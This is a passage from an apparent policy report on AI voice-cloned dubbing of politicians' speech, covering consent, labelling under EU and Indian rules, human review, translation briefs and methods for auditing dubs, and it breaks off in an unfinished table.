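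On a platform, the account holder gives permission for dubbing but may not be the person speaking. An interviewer who switches on Meta's dubbing can't consent on behalf of a guest. Meta could ask whether everyone in the video has agreed, and use a stock voice if anyone hasn't.

Companies that make voice-cloning tools can also refuse to copy certain voices. Early in 2024, after a robocall imitated President Joe Biden, ElevenLabs began blocking users from cloning the voices of leading candidates in American and British elections. Such a block also prevents faithful dubs, so the candidate's office needs a way to lift it.

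Denmark's parliament has been considering a bill that would let people forbid realistic digital imitations of their voice or appearance, with an exception for satire. Make Influence reports that the bill was still pending in late August 2026. A law like this would let politicians block voice-cloned dubs but not subtitles.

### Labels and what viewers make of them

An office or a broadcaster should put the label in the picture itself, so that it remains visible if someone posts a short clip elsewhere. With automatic dubbing, the platform should add the label, because it always knows which track a viewer is hearing. When Google launched Aloud, an early dubbing tool, in 2022, it required publishers to state that their dubs were synthetic. According to Rijo, YouTube now labels its dubs "auto-dubbed", while Meta labels its dubs "Translated with Meta AI" and gives viewers a "Don't translate" option.

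Viewers can't learn from either label that the voice is a copy of the speaker's, or whether anybody has checked the words. "Translated with Meta AI" could also describe subtitles. A much more useful label would be "AI translation in a copy of the speaker's voice, not checked by a translator".

Before the European Union adopted a set of icons for labelling AI content, researchers tested several designs on people in a number of member states. According to the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* (2026), people readily noticed all the designs, but those with a word such as "modified" were significantly more noticeable and clear.

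Studies of other AI content suggest that labels can influence people too much or too little. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi reported in 2024 that people rated headlines as less accurate when they were labeled as AI-generated, even if the headlines were true. The nearly 5,000 American and British participants tended to assume that AI had written the headlines without human supervision. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky showed people a fake video of someone confessing to a crime or other wrongdoing. Many participants relied on the confession when judging the person, even after a specific warning that the video was fake, including some who believed the warning.

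Neither study tested dubs, but the same pattern would be troubling in them, because a label could make viewers doubt an accurate translation while they still believe a false tone. Saying that a translator has checked the dub might reduce the unwarranted doubt, since much of it seems to come from the assumption that no human was involved.

### Access to the original

When the original recording is available, the few people who know both languages can check the dub for everyone else. That is how Fridman's audience caught the wrist line. A speaker's office has the recording and often a script, so it can publish both. A broadcaster can offer the original as a second audio track, or play a few seconds of it before the translation starts, as radio news programmes often do. Platforms should label the source recording "Original". The menu for the Zelensky interview listed it as "English (UK)".

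This duty is the cheapest of the five, and it protects speakers as well as audiences. A minister accused of saying something that appears only in the dub can point to the original recording.

### Human review before release

A reviewer has to know both languages and listen to the finished dub, because a translator who approves only the text can't detect a wrong tone. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) define human review of text as a deliberate examination of the substance by somebody with relevant knowledge, so a spelling check or cursory approval doesn't count. The review also stops counting if AI makes a substantive change afterwards. By the same logic, a translator's approval of a script would not cover the voice that software adds later.

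An office that commissions a dub can ask the speaker what an ambiguous phrase meant, but it also has a motive to make the speaker sound better. A broadcaster that shows the office's dub as news should check it against the original, as it would check a press release. When the broadcaster makes the dub, its editors should take responsibility for it, with outside help if nobody on the staff knows the language.

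Platforms can't pay translators to check every dub on millions of channels, and publishers can check only the languages they know. A ministry in Karnataka can judge an English dub of a Kannada speech, but probably not a Korean dub of an English one. However, platforms can identify the verified accounts of heads of government, ministries and parties. They could turn off automatic voice cloning for these accounts until a named person has approved the dub. Clips of the same politicians on news channels would be harder to catch.

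A 2024 American health rule offers a test for when a machine translation needs human review. The Department of Health and Human Services requires health programmes that receive federal money to have a qualified human translator check a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, technical or non-literal language. A federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity in October 2025 but left the translation requirement in place.

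The rule doesn't apply to political speech, but its criteria suit such speech well. An announcement about who may vote is critical to people's rights, and Zelensky's remark about hitting hands was non-literal. A mayor's holiday greeting would usually need no review, although Modi's greeting to the Maldives shows that a routine message can also be badly mistranslated.

### Corrections that reach the people who heard the mistake

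Anyone who watched Fridman's interview only on the first day could have missed the correction and still believe that Zelensky had gone easy on corruption. Psychologists have found since the 1990s that people often keep relying on information after learning it is false, so a correction should come soon, before the first impression settles.

Platforms are in the best position to reach those viewers. YouTube could use its viewing records to notify everyone who heard the faulty sentence. Fingerprinting would help it find copied clips. This technique reduces a recording to a short description that software can look up even after somebody has altered the file. A broadcaster rarely knows who was watching, so it should correct the mistake in the same programme and language. The speaker's office may well notice an error first, as Siddaramaiah's did, and it has the contacts to warn other outlets.

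EU law requires that a person whose reputation is damaged by a false statement in a television programme have a right of reply or an equivalent remedy. Data protection law also lets people have inaccurate personal data corrected, with exemptions for journalism. Both rights belong to the speaker, who has little reason to use them when a translation error is flattering, so they don't help viewers in that case.

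### What a speaker's approval settles

Even when a speaker has approved both the clone and the English text, the audience needs the label and the original. Suppose Zelensky had approved "we slapped everyone on the wrist". He would have told Ukrainians that he had cracked down on corruption and Americans that he had been lenient. That difference would be newsworthy, and viewers could discover it only by comparing the two versions.

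One of the Commission's examples of a deep fake is a video in which a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulates employees on the year's results. The company has to label the video even though the executive would presumably have approved it. Under the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content*, labelling a deep fake does not excuse anyone from legal requirements to obtain the consent of the person shown.

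### Faithful dubs under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act defines a deep fake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, things or events and "would falsely appear to a person to be authentic or truthful". A faithful dub can be a deep fake, because content only has to falsely appear to be one or the other. Suppose a dub has a prime minister say "We will not forget this" in English, in a perfect copy of his voice, with his words translated accurately and his anger preserved. The dub resembles an existing person, because the European Commission counts a voice as part of a person. It is truthful about what he said, but it can still falsely appear authentic. The Commission takes "authentic" to mean that content is what it purports to be in its source or creation process, and he never spoke the English sentence.

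The Commission doesn't mention dubbing in its discussion of deep fakes, but its examples support this reading. It counts audio in which cloned voices of a podcast's regular presenters discuss the news as a deep fake, but not a radio broadcast in which software has adjusted the volume and reduced noise without changing the speakers' words or "their way of speaking". Dubbing replaces all the words and usually changes the way of speaking too.

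A publisher would be unwise to leave a voice-cloned dub of a politician unlabelled, even if it expects viewers to know that the prime minister doesn't speak English. The Commission takes the audience's expectations into account, but it also tells publishers to consider children, older people and others who may be easier to mislead. It says that deceiving part of the foreseeable audience may be enough for content to count as falsely appearing authentic. The publisher need not intend to deceive anyone. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, though, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the law means.

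A dub in a stock voice is harder to classify. It doesn't sound like the prime minister, but the Commission interprets "existing" to include people who could plausibly exist. A realistic stock voice might therefore count if listeners took it for a human interpreter. Eight associations of European broadcasters objected to this broad interpretation when it appeared in the draft. Their *Joint Letter To EVP Virkkunen AI Labelling and Transparency Guidelines* (2026) predicted "banner blindness", in which viewers stop noticing labels because so many appear on harmless material. The final guidelines kept the interpretation. The broadcasters' warning is persuasive for background scenery, but much less so for a president's voice.

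Article 50(4) of the Act puts the labelling duty on the deployer, meaning whoever uses the AI system under its own authority. A broadcaster that clones a president's voice is a deployer, and so is a minister's office that decides to have AI make the dub. An office that orders a dub from an agency and lets the agency choose the method is not a deployer, nor is a broadcaster or platform that only transmits someone else's dub.

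Automatic dubbing is harder to classify. YouTube chooses the model and the default setting, while the channel can review the result or switch the feature off. The European Commission treats whoever decides whether and how to use a system as having authority over it, so YouTube looks at least as responsible as the channel. The Act also doesn't cover people who make deep fakes in a personal capacity and post them on social media, according to the Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. An admirer who dubs a president's speech for no money therefore doesn't have to label it, however many people watch it.

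### The exception for unchanged meaning

Article 50(2) gives toolmakers a separate duty to put machine-readable marks in what their systems produce. It exempts systems that do not substantially alter the input data or its meaning. A toolmaker might argue that a faithful dub qualifies for the exemption because it changes only the sound.

The Commission's guidelines largely rule out this argument. They exempt AI translations of text but require marking for "synthesis of realistic speech in a specific person's voice". A voice-cloned dub of the prime minister's warning would therefore need a mark, although an English subtitle would not. The Commission also considers whether a change affects "meaning, style or intent", so a system that kept the meaning but lost the anger might not qualify for the exception. The exception does not help a broadcaster, because it covers the toolmaker's hidden marks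 and not the visible label.

A publisher need not label AI-generated text on matters of public interest if a human has reviewed it and somebody holds editorial responsibility. In *Transparency of media content generated by AI* (2025), VAUNET, which represents Germany's private broadcasters, argues that their edited programmes deserve the same exception. This would remove an oddity, since a broadcaster can publish a reviewed AI translation of a president's speech on its website without a label but must label the same translation when a cloned voice reads it. But it could also leave listeners unaware that the president never said the English words, even if an editor had checked that they were right.

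### Dates, penalties and the code of practice

Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026. Toolmakers with systems already on the market had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, so both duties are now in force. Publishers don't have to label deep fakes made before August, and this exemption covers the Zelensky interview. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The limit for small and medium-sized companies is the lower of the two.

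The *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-generated Content* is voluntary, but the European Commission accepts it as a way to demonstrate compliance. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the Commission's page on the code. Signatories must show an icon or equivalent label at the start of a deep fake video, after interruptions such as advertisements, and at regular intervals where possible. Audio-only deep fakes need a short spoken disclaimer at the start. The code also encourages signatories to disclose what the AI has changed, which for a dub could include the language, voice and lip movements.

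The code requires signatories to fix missing or incorrect labels without undue delay, but sets no deadline for fixing incorrect translations. Its drafters explain that a label indicates whether content has an artificial origin, not whether it is trustworthy. A broadcaster could therefore comply fully while airing a correctly labelled dub in which a president promises the opposite of what he said.

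### India's exemption for translation

India's rules on synthetic media took effect on 20 February 2026, ten days after the government issued them, according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*. Hogan Lovells, in *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*, describes compulsory labels and provenance information, and a three-hour deadline for removing unlawful content after it is flagged. A mistranslation isn't normally unlawful, so the deadline would seldom help a politician misquoted in a dub.

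Unlike the AI Act, the Indian rules mention translation. According to the law firm JSA (2026), they exclude the use of computers solely to improve "accessibility, clarity, quality, translation, description, searchability or discoverability", provided this doesn't generate or manipulate any material part of the content. Nishith Desai Associates' *AI Generated Content and Combating Deepfakes* gives subtitles as an example. A voice-cloned dub generates an entire soundtrack, so it probably falls outside the exclusion even if the translation is perfect. A publisher could cite the government's statement that technical changes "without misrepresentation" need no label, reported in ThePrint's *AI-assisted content for educational purpose, clarity exempt from synthetic labelling* (2026), but it would be hard to describe a new voice speaking new words as a technical change.

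The draft had no such exemption, and it would have required a label covering 10% of the picture or playing through the first 10% of an audio recording. WITNESS (2025), a human rights organisation that works with video, objected that the draft would stigmatise independent journalists and others with few resources who use AI for captions and translation. The government dropped the 10% requirement and added the exclusions.

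Both the Indian exemption and the EU's exception for unchanged semantics depend on whether the software has materially altered the content, which a platform that publishes translations automatically doesn't know. When Grok added anti-India campaigns to Modi's greeting, it manipulated a material part of his message and presumably lost the Indian exemption, but nobody could have known that without reading the Dhivehi. Platforms would do better to label every automatic translation in the same way, whether or not it is accurate.

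### Unreviewed dubs or no dubs

The best argument for releasing dubs without review is that most speeches will never have a human translator. Suppose a mayor warns of a flood in a language that a third of the town doesn't understand, and the nearest interpreter is two hours away. A clumsy dub released immediately would help those residents more than an excellent one released after the flood. Compulsory review would also favour politicians and broadcasters with money, and speakers of widely used languages. There is demand for dubs. YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, wrote in February 2025 that viewers who chose a dubbed language accounted for more than 40% of watch time on videos with dubbed audio, though no one has independently audited the company's figures.

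Interpreters reply that a translation people can't check may be worse than none. *The Scariest AI Interpreting and Translation True Stories* (rpstranslations, 2026), from a professional interpreter's blog, describes the arrest of a Palestinian construction worker in October 2017. He had posted a photograph of himself beside a bulldozer with an Arabic caption that meant "good morning". Facebook translated it into Hebrew as "attack them", and Israeli police questioned him for several hours. According to reports at the time, no Arabic-speaking officer had read the original. Without the translation, the police would have needed to find someone who knew Arabic.

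The blog also describes a traffic stop in Pennsylvania in 2018, when a state trooper used Google Translate to ask a Spanish speaker for permission to search his luggage and vehicle. Google Translate translated one of the man's answers as "you already see the see a bear for the girl". The trooper didn't use the professionally translated consent forms in his own vehicle. A court suppressed the evidence, and an appeals court upheld that decision in 2021.

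Translation systems have improved greatly since then, so these cases are weak evidence of current error rates. But the Pennsylvania case undermines the assumption that machine translation reaches only people who would otherwise have no translation. A free tool can also replace a better option that is already available. A broadcaster with a staff interpreter might be tempted to use machine translation instead, which would leave its audience worse off.

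In the United States, the SAFE-AI Task Force, a coalition that includes interpreters, published guidance in 2024 that lists accountability for errors among its basic principles. A human interpreter can ask the speaker what a phrase meant, refuse to guess, and face discipline for misconduct. Human involvement does not guarantee accuracy, as the Iranian interpreter who replaced Syria with Bahrain showed, but it gives people someone to question.

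Unreviewed dubs are easiest to justify in languages with few human translators, but machines also make the most mistakes in those languages. A Kanuri speaker has more to gain from an automatic dub than a German speaker does, but is also much more likely to hear something invented. A rule that required a minimum average accuracy score would deny Kanuri speakers the dub, while ignoring the score would expose them to fabrications without warning.

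Most of the benefit comes from the translation, and copying the speaker's voice adds very little. People who can read could have subtitles at once, and those who can't could have a plainly synthetic stock voice, with a notice that nobody has checked the words. A mayor's flood warning would lose nothing important this way, and the publisher could add a copy of the mayor's voice once a translator had listened to the dub. For a president's speech on a ceasefire, publishers should hold back even the stock voice if a qualified interpreter is available, because other governments may act on the first version they hear.

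## How to specify faithfulness for a dub

Before the translation starts, the publisher has to define in writing what counts as a faithful dub, so that a reviewer can check the dub against that definition. For a dub of a president, for example, the publisher has to decide whether to keep a slip of the tongue and whether an idiom may be replaced with a local one. An interpreter who is asked only to check that the dub is faithful has to guess the answers, and two careful interpreters could answer differently without either being wrong.

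### Briefs, standards and term lists

Translators already work from briefs, and standards bodies have formalized this practice. Under ASTM's *Standard Practice for Language Translation* (2025), an American standard, the client and the translator agree on written specifications, the translator follows them, and evaluators judge the result by them. ASTM accepts that there "can be many correct translations", depending on the specifications and the translator's choices. The international counterpart, ISO's *Translation projects* (2024), replaced a 2012 document and places more emphasis on risk assessment and the client's share of the responsibility. Crossley, in *ISO 11669*, describes the ISO document as guidance, unlike the standard used to certify translation companies.

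Neither document explains how to measure quality, though ISO has a separate standard, ISO 5060, for evaluating translations. ASTM's standard also excludes interpreting, and its previous edition defined translation as a written product, a definition that covers a dub's script but not its voice.

A publisher could start from the checklist in *Structured Specifications and Translation Parameters (version 6.0)*, a 2012 web page from a research group at Brigham Young University. It has 21 entries for a client to fill in, including audience, purpose, terminology and register. In one example of purpose, the source was meant to persuade young people to join a political movement, but the translation is for foreign journalists who want to understand the movement's goals. The translator adapts the text fully to the new audience unless the client asks for something else, which House would call a covert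 translation. A publisher dubbing a politician would need to override that default and add the missing entries for tone, emphasis and emotion.

Term lists and style guides settle recurring choices. NHK could have put its preferred Chinese name for the Senkaku Islands on a term list. A style guide can also cover how something is said. In its 2008 handbook, Reuters told journalists to translate quotations idiomatically and match the tone of the original. That is a sound aim, but a translator would still have to decide what to do about a stammer or a pun.

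Language models respond to briefs. Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026), in *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, gave models English sentences to translate with and without a short description of the setting, audience and tone. Another model then scored each translation from 0 to 100 for how well it suited the description. For French, Indonesian and Ukrainian, the brief raised one model's scores by 12 to 16 points on speech but made almost no difference on news. Describing the situation ("this is a conversation between friends") helped more than giving an order ("use an informal tone"). Native speakers also rated some of the translations. One gave a Khmer sentence 100 for meaning but 50 for suitability, commenting, "Perfect translation, but the tone is too harsh".

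A model can also apply a brief too strongly. When Merx and colleagues told one that "I am glad that you agree" was a sarcastic message between friends, it produced "Ah, super que tu sois d'accord, finalement". The added *finalement* ("in the end") makes the sarcasm obvious. That suits a chat between friends, but in a minister's dub it would add a jab that wasn't in the original speech.

The brief also determines what evaluators count as a serious error. In *Specification-Aware Machine Translation and Evaluation for Purpose Alignment*, Kayano and Sugawara (2025) translated statements of corporate philosophy from 33 Japanese companies. Their brief stressed appeal to investors, so they gave each style error a weight of 1.5 and each accuracy error 0.7. ChatGPT did best when it revised Google's translation according to the brief, and it did better than the companies' official English versions.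 One of its revisions changed the "energy" that moves people to a "spark". An airline may welcome that change, but a broadcaster who used the same weights for a finance minister's words would treat a clumsy phrase as about twice as bad as a mistranslation.

The benefit of the brief itself was less certain. When Kayano and Sugawara added it to a plain request for a translation, one expert's error score for ChatGPT fell from 1.04 to 0.70, while the other's barely changed, from 1.28 to 1.29.

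### Two correct translations of the same article

Researchers at NHK commissioned two English versions of each of 377 Japanese articles by the news agency Jiji Press for a shared task at the 2025 Workshop on Asian Translation. The translators wrote one version to follow the Japanese wording and sentence structure closely, and edited the other to read like English news while preserving the content and intent of the report (Shirai, Kinugawa and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the WAT 2025 Shared Task on Japanese–English Article-level News Translation*). The news-style versions were about 5% longer.

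A scholar studying how Jiji frames its stories needs the literal version, and a newspaper editor needs the other. Both are correct, but a translator who gave the editor the literal one would not have followed the brief. Fridman's favourite replacements for the wrist line, "We hit everyone's hands" and "we cracked down hard on everyone", differ in much the same way. A dub has room for only one version, although an article can appear in both.

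Shirai and colleagues also set the harder task of producing something like the English article that Jiji itself had published on the same event. The one team that entered trained its system partly by using translations like the literal and news-style versions as examples of what to avoid, although these would have been good translations under the other briefs.

The team's system matched Jiji's wording more closely than OpenAI's GPT-4o did, with a BLEU score of 22.7 against 13.3. But when evaluators compared the two for adequacy, they preferred GPT-4o 67.5% of the time and the team's system 5.5%. A reference translation therefore can't replace a brief, because a system can copy the reference's phrasing and still translate badly.

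### Nine features and their order of priority

Court interpreters have the most detailed rules on manner, and the table below adapts many of them to dubbing. "Flag" means the translator marks the passage for the reviewer, who asks the speaker's office or, if that fails, tells the audience about the difficulty. The features are listed in order of priority, in case a dub cannot keep them all.

| Feature | The dub must keep | The translator may adapt | Flag it when |
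|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Claims and commitments | Who did or will do what, with every "not", number and condition | Grammar and word order | The recording is unclear |
| 2. Names | The person, place or body meant | Spelling and pronunciation | The choice of name takes a side in a dispute |
| 3. Hedges | How sure the speaker sounds | The word that conveys it | The hedge may only be politeness |
| 4. Deliberate ambiguity | Every reading that listeners to the source would find plausible | The wording | The target language forces a choice |
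| 5. Emphasis | The contrast it implies | Stress, word order or particles | The stress may be accidental |
| 6. Insults | The target and the strength | The image | No equivalent has the right strength |
| 7. Emotion | Its kind and rough strength | Pitch and pace | Listeners to the source disagree about it |
| 8. Register | The social distance | Pronouns, titles and verb forms | The speaker breaks the usual convention |
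| 9. Slips and hesitation | Those that bear on the content or on credibility | Ordinary "ers" and repeated words | The slip changes a fact |

The features at the top determine what the speaker is committed to, those in the middle convey attitude, and those at the bottom mostly affect how polished the speaker seems. If a line is too long for its slot, the translator should cut "ladies and gentlemen" before cutting "probably". The image in an idiom, exact timing and lip sync rank below all nine features. The order is only a default. If a minister waits four seconds before denying that he took money, for example, the reviewer should move that hesitation to the top and record why.

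Adding words can do as much harm as omitting them. The Washington State Administrative Office of the Courts' *Standards of Practice and Ethics for Washington State Judiciary Interpreters* (2021) forbids interpreters from inserting "I think" or "probably", or turning "No" into "No, Your Honor". It also forbids them from converting currencies or units of measurement. Dubbers should follow the same rules, since a minister who pledges 40 billion kronor has not pledged a sum in euros. A caption can give the conversion.

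A translated insult should be as strong as the original, even if the words differ. Indiana Courts forbids interpreters to tone down what a speaker says, and Washington's courts ask for an equally offensive expression in the other language. Interpreters should also keep an ambiguity if the other language allows it, and otherwise tell the court. Washington's courts and the Judicial Council of California's *Professional Standards and Ethics for California Court Interpreters* (2013) both use the example of a lawyer who asks, "Where did the car hit you?", which could mean a place on the road or a part of the body.

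Court interpreters in California let a witness's timidity or force come through in their own voices, but they tone down the emotion slightly if the witness bursts into tears. A dub should instead aim for the original strength, because its audience, unlike a jury, can't hear the speaker directly.

Slips also need a compromise, in which the dub keeps errors and corrections but not every hesitation. Interpreters in both states reproduce false starts and even a lawyer's wrong date, though neither state has them imitate a stutter. NAJIT's *On Verbatim* justifies keeping hesitations because they bear on the speaker's credibility. But a dub that reproduced every "er" would be tiring, and the synthesizer might well make the speaker sound more nervous than in the original. If a minister says "million" and then corrects it to "billion", the dub should include both words. If she never corrects the mistake,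 the dub should keep it and a caption should point it out.

### When to drop the cloned voice, and what records to keep

If the words are right but the synthesizer can't produce the required delivery after a fixed number of attempts, say three, the publisher should stop using the cloned voice for that sentence. Without a limit, staff may settle for the least bad of fifty versions. Subtitles are the best substitute because viewers can hear the speaker's own anger or irony. The publisher should also use them when competent listeners can't agree whether a remark was a joke or a threat. If several sentences fail, subtitling the whole speech is better than switching back and forth between the cloned voice and subtitles.

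A neutral voice is useful on radio and for people who can't read subtitles, preferably with the original audible underneath. It works for plain statements and figures, but badly for sentences whose meaning depends on stress. For those, a narrator can describe the delivery, for example with "she said, to laughter". Reuters tells reporters to mention a smile or a wink if it affects the sense of a quotation, and to use reported speech where a direct quotation would cause trouble.

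For the records, a publisher could adopt W3C's *Dubbing and Audio description Profiles of TTML2* (2026), a draft file format from the organisation that sets web standards, with editors from Netflix and the BBC. A script in this format can hold the original text beside the translation, with the speaker, the start and end times and the stage the script has reached, from first transcript to final recording. Users can add their own annotations, such as "stress on *banks*". The publisher should also keep:

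- the original recording and every version of the dub
- the brief, with the date of each change
- the name of the person or model behind each version of the text, and of the voice software
- each flagged passage, with the decision and the reason for it
- the name of whoever listened to the final dub and approved it

With records like these, Fridman could have looked up which translator or model chose "slapped everyone on the wrist" and checked whether the same one had mishandled other idioms.

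### A finance minister's four sentences

Suppose a finance minister gives a televised press conference in English, and a German broadcaster wants to dub it. Reporters have heard that her government promised tax cuts to both banks and small businesses. She says:

> We will probably balance the budget next year. We did not promise the BANKS a tax cut. My predecessor kicked the can down the road for six years. He was always so careful with your money.

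She draws out the "so" in a flat voice, and the reporters laugh. The broadcaster's brief covers everything that applies to the whole statement:

- **Purpose:** German viewers should be able to judge what she said and how she said it.
- **Audience:** The dub is for the evening news, whose viewers may know nothing about her predecessor.
- **Terms:** "Budget" is *Haushalt*, and "tax cut" is *Steuersenkung*.
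- **Names:** She names nobody, so the dub doesn't either. A caption may identify the predecessor.
- **Register:** She speaks plainly to the public, so the dub uses everyday German and the formal *Sie*.
- **Emotion:** She is calm and dry, and never angry.
- **Slips and hesitation:** She makes none, so the dub adds none.
- **Timing:** A sentence may run half a second over. Lip sync is off, and the reporters' laughter stays.
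- **Review:** An editor who knows both languages compares the finished dub with the recording.

The rest of the specification goes sentence by sentence.

| English | The dub must keep | The translator may change | A German version that qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| We will probably balance the budget next year. | The forecast, its date and "probably" | The word for "probably" | Nächstes Jahr werden wir den Haushalt wahrscheinlich ausgleichen. |
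| We did not promise the BANKS a tax cut. | The denial, the contrast with others, and the doubt about whether anyone else has a promise | Word order | Den BANKEN haben wir keine Steuersenkung versprochen. |
| My predecessor kicked the can down the road for six years. | The charge of putting things off, the six years and the informal style | The can and the road | Mein Vorgänger hat das Problem sechs Jahre lang vor sich hergeschoben. |
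| He was always so careful with your money. | Praise on the surface, and mockery that is mild but obvious | The means of signalling the mockery | Er ist immer so sorgsam mit Ihrem Geld umgegangen. |

If the forecast runs too long, *wohl* can replace *wahrscheinlich* and save two syllables.

The denial needs the most care. "Wir haben nicht den Banken eine Steuersenkung versprochen" strongly implies that somebody else was promised a tax cut, which the minister only hinted at. Stressing *Steuersenkung* instead of *Banken* would suggest that the banks had been offered some other favour. If the editor can't tell from the recording whether she meant to stress "banks", the broadcaster should ask her office, and use subtitles if it gets no answer in time.

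German has different words for a male predecessor (*Vorgänger*) and a female one (*Vorgängerin*), and only the "He" in the next sentence shows which is right. A system that translates one sentence at a time would have to guess.

For the ironic remark, the first step is to have the synthesizer reproduce the drawn-out "so". If the result still sounds sincere, the translator may add the particle *ja* ("Er ist ja immer so sorgsam…"), which marks the statement as something everyone supposedly knows without adding a claim. If that fails too, viewers should hear the minister's own voice with a subtitle. "Er war nie sorgsam" ("He was never careful") is not acceptable, because it replaces her mockery with a flat accusation.

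### Context that the brief did not foresee

Reuters prefers guiding principles to rigid rules, according to the introduction to its handbook, because rules restrict journalists' ability to work. The same objection applies to this approach. For example, a sensible term list would translate the minister's "kicking the can down the road" with the usual German equivalent, *auf die lange Bank schieben*, "to push onto the long bench". But *Bank* also means "bank", so right after a sentence about banks the idiom would sound like a pun, which whoever drew up the list could hardly have foreseen.

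The objection is right about fixed wording, which is why the specification for the minister's idiom requires an informal charge of delay but leaves the wording to the translator. A translator who notices the pun can choose *vor sich hergeschoben* and stay within the specification. The results from Merx and colleagues also support describing the situation rather than issuing orders. In another of their tests, a model that first wrote its own brief from the surrounding paragraph achieved 71% to 80% of the gain it got from a human-edited brief. Giving one of the models only the paragraph made its translations slightly worse. A system could therefore update the brief as a speech develops, with an editor approving the changes.

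Events can also change how a recorded remark sounds. A minister's joke about her predecessor will seem cruel if he dies on the morning of the broadcast. The dub should still keep the mockery, because she did mock him, and a caption can state that she spoke before his death. The broadcaster may also decide not to show the clip.

If a brief is wrong, the publisher should be free to change it before release, with a dated note explaining why. Changing it after a complaint, so that a faulty dub meets the new version, would defeat the brief's purpose. Even a good brief leaves room for disagreement. Kayano and Sugawara found that the same expert sometimes marked a phrase as an error in one translation and let it pass in another. A live dub allows no time for questions or second attempts. A publisher who can't delay the broadcast by a few minutes should therefore use subtitles or a human interpreter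 for any speech where a wrong tone could do harm.

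## How to audit a dub

An auditor can check the finished dub against a written brief, but no single method covers everything in the brief. An editor can spot a missing "probably" by reading the translated script, but the script doesn't show which word the synthetic voice stresses. Software that measures pitch can locate that stress.

### Two faulty dubs of one speech

Suppose the German broadcaster receives two candidate dubs of the finance minister's four sentences. Dub A sounds convincing but contains two mistranslations. It leaves *wahrscheinlich* ("probably") out of the budget forecast, which turns the forecast into a promise. It also translates her idiom literally, as "Mein Vorgänger hat sechs Jahre lang die Dose die Straße hinuntergekickt", which will make many viewers picture a man kicking a can along a street.

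Dub B has the right words throughout, but the voice stresses "Steuersenkung" ("tax cut") in "Den Banken haben wir keine STEUERSENKUNG versprochen". The minister stressed "banks", so Dub B hints at some other favour for the banks.

These are the results to expect from each method:

| Method | A: missing "probably" | A: literal idiom | B: wrong stress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back-translation | Caught | Missed | Missed |
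| Bilingual annotator reading the script | Caught | Caught | Missed |
| Bilingual annotator hearing both recordings | Caught | Caught | Caught, if the brief mentions stress |
| Automatic metric | Slightly lower score | Lower score | Missed |
| Language model reading the script | Probably caught | Probably caught | Missed |
| Acoustic comparison | Missed | Missed | Flagged, if the software matches up the words |
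| Two-audience test | Caught, if a question covers certainty | Caught, if a question covers the predecessor | Caught, if a question covers other promises |

In back-translation, a second system translates the dub into the source language and the auditor compares the result with the original. An editor who knows no German can do this, and would see that "We will balance the budget next year" lacks "probably". But the literal idiom will probably come back as "My predecessor kicked the can down the road for six years", exactly what the minister said, because it is a common English idiom. The wrist line could have passed for the same reason, since a fairly literal Ukrainian translation of "we slapped everyone on the wrist" would be close to Zelensky's own phrase about hitting hands.

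Back-translation also hides register, since *Sie* and *du* both return as "you", and the second system's own mistakes cause false alarms. It is still an easy way to look for lost negatives, wrong names and wrong numbers. The auditor should start from a fresh transcript of the dub's audio, because the script won't show whether the synthesizer misread a figure.

A bilingual annotator can both find errors and explain them, given a reliable version of the source. In its 2026 evaluation, WMT gave translation systems raw automatic transcripts of speech but had people judge the translations against corrected transcripts. An auditor who relied on the dubbing system's own transcript would not notice that the system had misheard "can't" as "can".

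Hearing a translation may also change an annotator's opinion of it. In a study in the *Proceedings of the Tenth Conference on Machine Translation*, crowd workers rated ten systems by reading and by listening. The rankings were largely the same, but listeners sometimes distinguished systems that readers had not.

Automatic metrics score a translation, often by comparing it with a human translation. Two common ones, BLEU and COMET (a model trained on people's ratings), don't measure whether a translation conveys which words are stressed. When Chen and colleagues left out the training data that taught their translation model to mark stressed words, its BLEU score rose slightly, from 46.9 to 47.4, and its COMET score from 0.8347 to 0.8362. A publisher who relied on those scores would have preferred the model that could not convey emphasis.

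Acoustic comparison measures pitch, loudness and timing in both recordings. It can reliably detect a four-second pause that the dub removed, a missing laugh or a much flatter voice. It is less useful for judging attitude, because good dubbing actors follow the original's pitch only loosely, so their work would fail a strict comparison. Human auditors can best use it to choose which passages to listen to.

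### How reliable metrics and model judges are

WMT tests translation metrics every year by comparing their scores with people's. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, reported that language models were good at comparing whole translation systems but poor at comparing individual translations. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement with people on which of two systems was better, 0.849 on a scale from 0 to 1. For ranking translations of the same segment, it scored 0.489. chrF, a simple metric that counts the letter sequences a translation shares with a human one, scored 0.554. A control metric given only the translation scored 0.494.

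Based on those results, a broadcaster could have used GPT-4.1 to choose a dubbing tool but not to approve individual sentences. The organisers had deliberately picked difficult texts and could not fully explain why the simple metrics did so well.

Model judges improved in 2026. Tencent's *Hy-MT3* (2026) quotes official results in which Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 0.924 for comparing systems and 0.736 for segments, against 0.890 and 0.601 for chrF. WMT changed its segment measure between the two years, so the 0.736 can't be compared with GPT-4.1's 0.489. Gemini didn't need a human translation to compare with, which nobody has for a speech given an hour ago. COMETKiwi, an older metric that also needs no human translation, scored only 0.426 for segments.

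These scores measure how well a judge agrees with annotators overall, not how often it catches a critical error. *In the Blind* (2026) describes the human ratings behind WMT's 2026 evaluation of translation systems, in which annotators marked 561,481 errors and classed 49.1% of them as major, but recorded no error types. WMT's definition of a major error ranges from misrepresenting the source to "confusing wording", so the ratings alone can't show how well a judge detects a lost "not" or a wrong form of address.

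Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could find catastrophic translations, defined as those that one annotator had scored below 10 out of 100. They compared the metrics with a second annotator using F1, which combines the share of catastrophic translations a rater caught with the share of the translations it flagged that were in fact catastrophic.

| English into | Second annotator | Best automatic rater |
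|---|---|---|
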